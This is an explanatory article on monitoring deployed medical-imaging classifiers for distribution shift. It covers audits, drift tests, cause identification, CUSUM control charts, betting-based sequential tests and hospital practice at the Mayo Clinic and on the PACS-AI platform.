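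The labels could also have hidden a problem, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports and could become less accurate if radiologists changed how they write. Kore and colleagues describe a similar risk with manual audits. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because that used to be its mix of patients. The audit gives an error rate of 6.5%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.5%, but the audit still gives 6.5%. A shift detector could alert the hospital that its sample needs to change.

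Kore and colleagues simulated shifts by replacing part of a set of 4,000 X-rays with X-rays from one group of patients. The combined test detected the change when only 5% came from patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. It needed 40% when the replacements came from men, and with 500 X-rays it never came close to detecting that change. Roschewitz and colleagues detected changes in the share of women with far fewer images, perhaps because their self-supervised encoders were better than the autoencoder.

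A change of imaging equipment can be detectable and harmful. Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, built a classifier that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The equipment manufacturer, the patient's age and the hospital department together explained 20% of the variance in its embeddings. A drift test gave a p-value of 0.41 on images like those used in training and less than 0.001 on images from other manufacturers' equipment. The classifier's AUC also fell on every set of images from other manufacturers' equipment.

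### Why unlabelled images cannot settle harm

An outbreak and a change of scanner can raise the number of flagged X-rays by the same amount. Suppose a hospital's classifier flags 100 of 1,000 X-rays after a scanner change. Perhaps 90 of those patients have pneumonia if an outbreak caused the increase, but only 45 if the scanner did. The same 1,000 images could, in principle, occur in either case, so the hospital could not calculate from the images alone whether about half its flags were wrong.

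Methods that estimate accuracy without labels assume, for example, that the classifier's confidence still reflects how often it is right. Badea and colleagues note that such estimates fail when a shift changes only the confidence or only the errors. The models they trained to predict the classifier's error on each X-ray explained only 6% to 8% of the variance.

Some monitors therefore test for harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its normal level. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose running two separate tests. One compares the distributions of the data. The other compares the model's performance M before and after deployment:

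M_before − M_after > τ

where τ is the largest drop that doctors would accept. A harmless shift should trigger the first test but not the second.

The performance test needs diagnoses for new patients. The hospital needs about 70 patients with pneumonia to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% four times out of five, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, radiologists would have to read about 1,400 randomly chosen X-rays. Checking only the flagged X-rays would take less work but would never reveal a missed case. When an AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital no longer has a radiologist's reading to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

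A shift detector can make this work more efficient by signaling when the hospital should order the extra readings. But regular audits are still necessary, because some harmful changes, such as new diagnostic criteria, don't alter the images.

### Naming the cause of a shift

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. If pneumonia has become more common, the hospital can often correct the classifier's probabilities with a simple formula. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that applying the same formula after a change of scanner can make the probabilities much worse. Their procedure is meant to identify the cause without new labels.

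It begins by estimating how common each diagnosis is in the new images. Let wᵢ be the new prevalence of diagnosis i divided by its reference prevalence, and p(i|x) the classifier's probability of diagnosis i for image x. The method chooses the ratios w that bring

(1/m) Σₓ p(i|x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j|x)

as close as possible to the reference prevalence of each diagnosis, where the outer sum runs over the m new images. In other words, it looks for the change in prevalence that, when undone, would restore the old one.

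For example, suppose 10% of reference patients have pneumonia and a cloudy patch appears on the X-rays of 80% of sick and 5% of healthy patients. A well-calibrated classifier then gives a 64% probability of pneumonia with a patch and 2.3% without one. Patches appear on 12.5% of reference X-rays, but on 20% of the new ones. If the prevalence of pneumonia has doubled to 20%, w is 2 for pneumonia and 0.89 for healthy patients. The formula turns 64% into 40% and 2.3% into 2.5%, and the average over the new images is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. This average matches the reference prevalence, so the estimate for the new images is 20%.

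The program then resamples the reference set so that 20% of its patients have pneumonia, and repeats the tests:

| Embeddings after resampling | Outputs before and after resampling | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No longer differ | Not needed | Prevalence has changed |
| Still differ | Differed before, but no longer | Prevalence and images have both changed |
| Still differ | Any other result | Only the images have changed |

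Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure 200 times for each simulated shift, and counted a result as correct only if the procedure both detected the shift and named the right kind:

| True cause | New images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
| Both prevalence and the images | 1,000 | 85% |

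The averages for combined shifts cover a wide range of results. The procedure was always right about retinal photographs that differed in both source and prevalence, but only 77% of the time about chest X-rays that differed in both scanner and prevalence. The 77% figure, which comes from tests with 1,000 images, is inconsistent with Roschewitz and colleagues' conclusion that 500 images are enough for more than 80% accuracy on every kind of shift.

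At best, the procedure can show the hospital that the images have changed but the prevalence of pneumonia has not. It cannot distinguish stronger sharpening from an influx of younger patients, because both change the images without necessarily changing prevalence. Sharpening can even look like a rise in prevalence if it makes the classifier flag more healthy patients.

Metadata can help with the rest. If the image files record the software version and the patient's age, the hospital can check whether the alarm coincides with a change in either. It could also scan a test object before and after the update, because patients can't cause a difference between those two scans.

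### Testing every day

If the hospital runs its test every day at the 5% level and nothing changes, it should expect 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of a month without a false alarm is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may well ignore an alarm caused by a harmful shift.

Dividing a daily test's 5% threshold by 365 limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. But a day's p-value must then fall below 0.00014 to raise an alarm. A permutation test with 999 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so the monitor would never raise one. With enough shuffles, detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in a known coordinate takes about 1,080 images per group, compared with 393 at the 5% threshold.

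#### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a production process has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) applied them to embeddings. Each day, the researchers calculated the average similarity between the new embeddings and the mean reference embedding. The simplest chart raises an alarm when this value is more than three standard deviations from its usual level.

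A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up small deviations:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where xᵢ is the value on day i, μ is its usual level and k is a small allowance, often half a standard deviation. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h, often four standard deviations. A matching sum covers downward changes.

Suppose the sharpening update raises the daily value to 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations above its usual level over the next week. With k = 0.5, the sum after each day is 0.7, 0.6, 1.6, 2.0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.2, so the alarm sounds on the seventh day. The simpler chart would not raise an alarm that week, because the highest daily value is 1.8 and its limit is three.

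If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the average number of days until an alarm is:

| Chart | No change | Change of 0.5 standard deviations | Change of 1 | Change of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-deviation limits | 370 | 155 | 44 | 2 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10 | 3 |

The standard deviation here is that of the daily averages, not of single images. If each day has 100 independent images, the averages vary only a tenth as much as single images do, so limits calculated from single images would be ten times too wide. Weekends are another difficulty, since a hospital that takes mostly emergency X-rays on Sundays will have a different average on Sundays than on weekdays.

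Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In one test, the share of CT slices from the wrong viewing angle rose from 0–1% to 3–5% after a month. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days later, while the simpler chart first did so on day 34. When children's X-rays began to appear among those of adults, the CUSUM chart reacted quickly but had already raised false alarms. These shifts came from a few very different images a day. The simulations didn't test updates that change every image slightly, such as sharpening.

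#### Checking a window against a fixed bound

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) describes a method that uses the reference images once, rather than comparing every new window with the whole set. It uses them to find confidence thresholds and a lower bound on the share of images that should exceed each threshold. For example, the classifier's confidence might be above 0.7 for at least 90% of images. If the share in new windows keeps falling below the bound, the inputs have probably changed.

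The method needs about 100,000 times less computing time than the best competing method in the paper's tests, and the computing time per check doesn't grow with the reference set. The bound holds with a chosen high probability, but this doesn't limit false alarms over a year of windows. The observed share also varies by chance from window to window, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points for windows of 100 images and a true share of 90%. If the new sharpening made the classifier more confident, the share would rise and no lower bound would detect the change.

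#### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Sequentially valid tests let the hospital check after every image without increasing the risk of a false alarm. One way to build such a test is with imaginary bets. Suppose half of all reference images have a sharpness score above some value. The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets 20% of its current total on each new image scoring above that value. A win multiplies the total by 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.8.

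If nothing has changed, these bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. A monitor that raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most that chance of a false alarm, however long it runs. If the update raises the share of high scores to 60%, the money grows by about 2% per image and typically reaches 20 units after about 150 images.

The bets are fair only if they are based on the true middle score, and a finite reference set gives only an estimate of it. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve this by calculating the exact odds for each new image's rank among the reference images, given the ranks of earlier new images. With 99 reference scores, there are 100 gaps in which a new score can fall, counting the two ends, and the first new score has a 1% chance of falling in each. If three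 of the first 50 new scores fell in the top gap, the next has a (3 + 1)/(100 + 50), or 2.7%, chance of falling there. The early high scores suggest that the reference set contains, by chance, few such images, so another high score is weaker evidence of a shift.

Kuang and Xia also prove that a reference set of fixed size limits the power of any test that makes no assumption about the distribution. Collecting more new images does not remove this limit, because at some point the test can't distinguish a shift from a reference set that is unrepresentative by chance.

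A long quiet period also makes the simple betting test slow to detect a later change. After 1,000 images without a change, the monitor has lost almost all its money, and it would need about 1,160 images after an update, instead of 150, to reach 20 units. Methods called e-detectors usually avoid this by starting a new bet at every step. They control the average time until a false alarm, but not the probability of ever raising one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* proves this control for large reference sets and finds that as few as 30 reference examples work well in practice.

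| Method | Guarantee if nothing changes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | 5% chance of a false alarm each day | Independent images |
| Control chart | A chosen average time to a false alarm | Daily values follow the assumed distribution |
| Window checked against a bound | A bound that holds with high probability | Reference images represent normal use |
| Rank-based betting | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | New and reference images are interchangeable |
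| E-detector | A minimum average time to a false alarm | A large enough reference set |

### When the hospital's own software changes

Silent changes can also come from outside the scanner. A software library may start decoding JPEG files slightly differently, or change how it averages pixels when it shrinks an X-ray to the encoder's input size. An archive may begin to compress the files it stores. These changes may not appear in the scanner's settings.

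A monitor can detect such a change if it uses the same prepared images as the classifier, because the change affects both. If it prepares its own copies, it may miss a fault in the classifier's software or raise an alarm about a fault in its own. New X-rays will also differ from the reference set from the first day if they arrive uncompressed and the reference set comes from a compressed archive.

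The hospital can detect software changes with a simple check that needs no statistics. It can keep a few dozen fixed image files, process them every day and compare the resulting pixels and embeddings with stored copies. Unchanged software should reproduce the stored values apart from tiny rounding differences, so any larger difference means the software has changed. The fixed files never pass through the scanner, so this check can't detect the sharpening update. But if the monitor raises an alarm and the fixed files still give the same embeddings, staff can look at the scanner and the patients instead of the software.

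### Slow drift and the reference set

Some monitors use last month's images as the reference set, as Kore and colleagues did with their moving 30-day periods. This works for sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose sharpness drifts by 0.01 standard deviations a week. The difference from a reference set that is always four weeks old never exceeds 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it in a known coordinate would take almost 10,000 images per group. The difference from a fixed reference set reaches 0.52 after a year, and 58 images per group are enough to detect it.

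Adding new images to a growing reference set has a similar effect. Kuang and Xia point out that images from after the change then become part of the reference set, which weakens later evidence of the change.

A fixed reference set has the opposite problem, because the monitor keeps raising alarms about the new sharpening after the hospital has accepted it. The sensible time to update the reference set is after someone has checked the model's performance on the new images. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, does something similar with scanner settings. According to Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, the clinic bases its limits for these settings on the data used to develop each algorithm, and staff may extend them once the algorithm has performed adequately with new settings. The old reference set is still worth keeping because it shows how much the images have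 changed in total.

### Replacing the monitoring encoder

The encoder can change too, for example when its developer releases a better version. Embeddings from two encoders are not comparable, even if both have 768 numbers, because the same coordinate can mean something different in each. Comparing the new encoder's embeddings with the old encoder's would make every image look shifted.

The hospital therefore has to recompute the reference embeddings, which it can do only if it has kept the images. It also has to recalculate the principal components, the kernel width and the alarm limits. Running the old and new encoders side by side for a few weeks would show whether the new one misses shifts that the old one detects, or raises more false alarms. This advice, like the check with fixed files, is based on how the tests work rather than on hospital trials.

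### What hospitals monitor in practice

The Mayo Clinic's system is one of the few that its operators have described in detail. Cook and colleagues monitor 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. They receive daily automatic alerts about technical failures and review control charts weekly. The system also alerts them when a new scanner model appears or a scanner setting falls outside its previous range.

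The problems they describe were more basic than a subtle change in pixels. Two algorithms stopped running because images no longer reached them. In one case, staff at the scanner had changed the text description of a type of scan, and the software that forwards the images no longer recognised it. A change in the technical systems caused the other failure. Weekly counts of how often each algorithm ran revealed both.

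Cook and colleagues describe monitoring scanner settings, patient characteristics, usage and failures, but not embeddings. Such a system would detect the hospital's sharpening update if the setting or software version appeared in the data it tracks. An embedding monitor is most useful when that information is missing or wrong.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that six Canadian hospitals have installed. It records every input, output and model version so staff can monitor the inputs for drift. It also tests each new model on live images before doctors see the results. At one hospital, 92 of 607 jobs failed over about six weeks, all because the imaging study contained no images of the type the model needed.

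Doctors at that hospital also rated the AI's results, and 78.1% of their 638 ratings were positive. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues note that doctors are more likely to review results that look wrong. The approval rate is therefore a biased estimate of accuracy, and a change in it could mean only that doctors started reviewing different cases.

Trials under real conditions have also revealed shifts that earlier tests missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services. When it ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, its developers found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the threshold. Testing on more equipment beforehand might have helped. *AI performance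 varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies of such systems have used one site and one device.

Most hospitals probably do less monitoring than these. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

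Evidence from outside medicine is thinner. Almansour and Tonguz ran their tests on an existing collection of aerial photographs, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* used a stream of bird photographs from another existing collection. Neither describes a monitor in daily use. Factories and websites may well run such monitors without publishing the results. Their conditions also differ from a hospital's. A photo-sharing site can fill a window of 500 images in seconds, so sample size is hardly a constraint, but its users change phones, apps and subjects all the time. Almost every test would detect some shift, and the hard part would be deciding which shifts matter.
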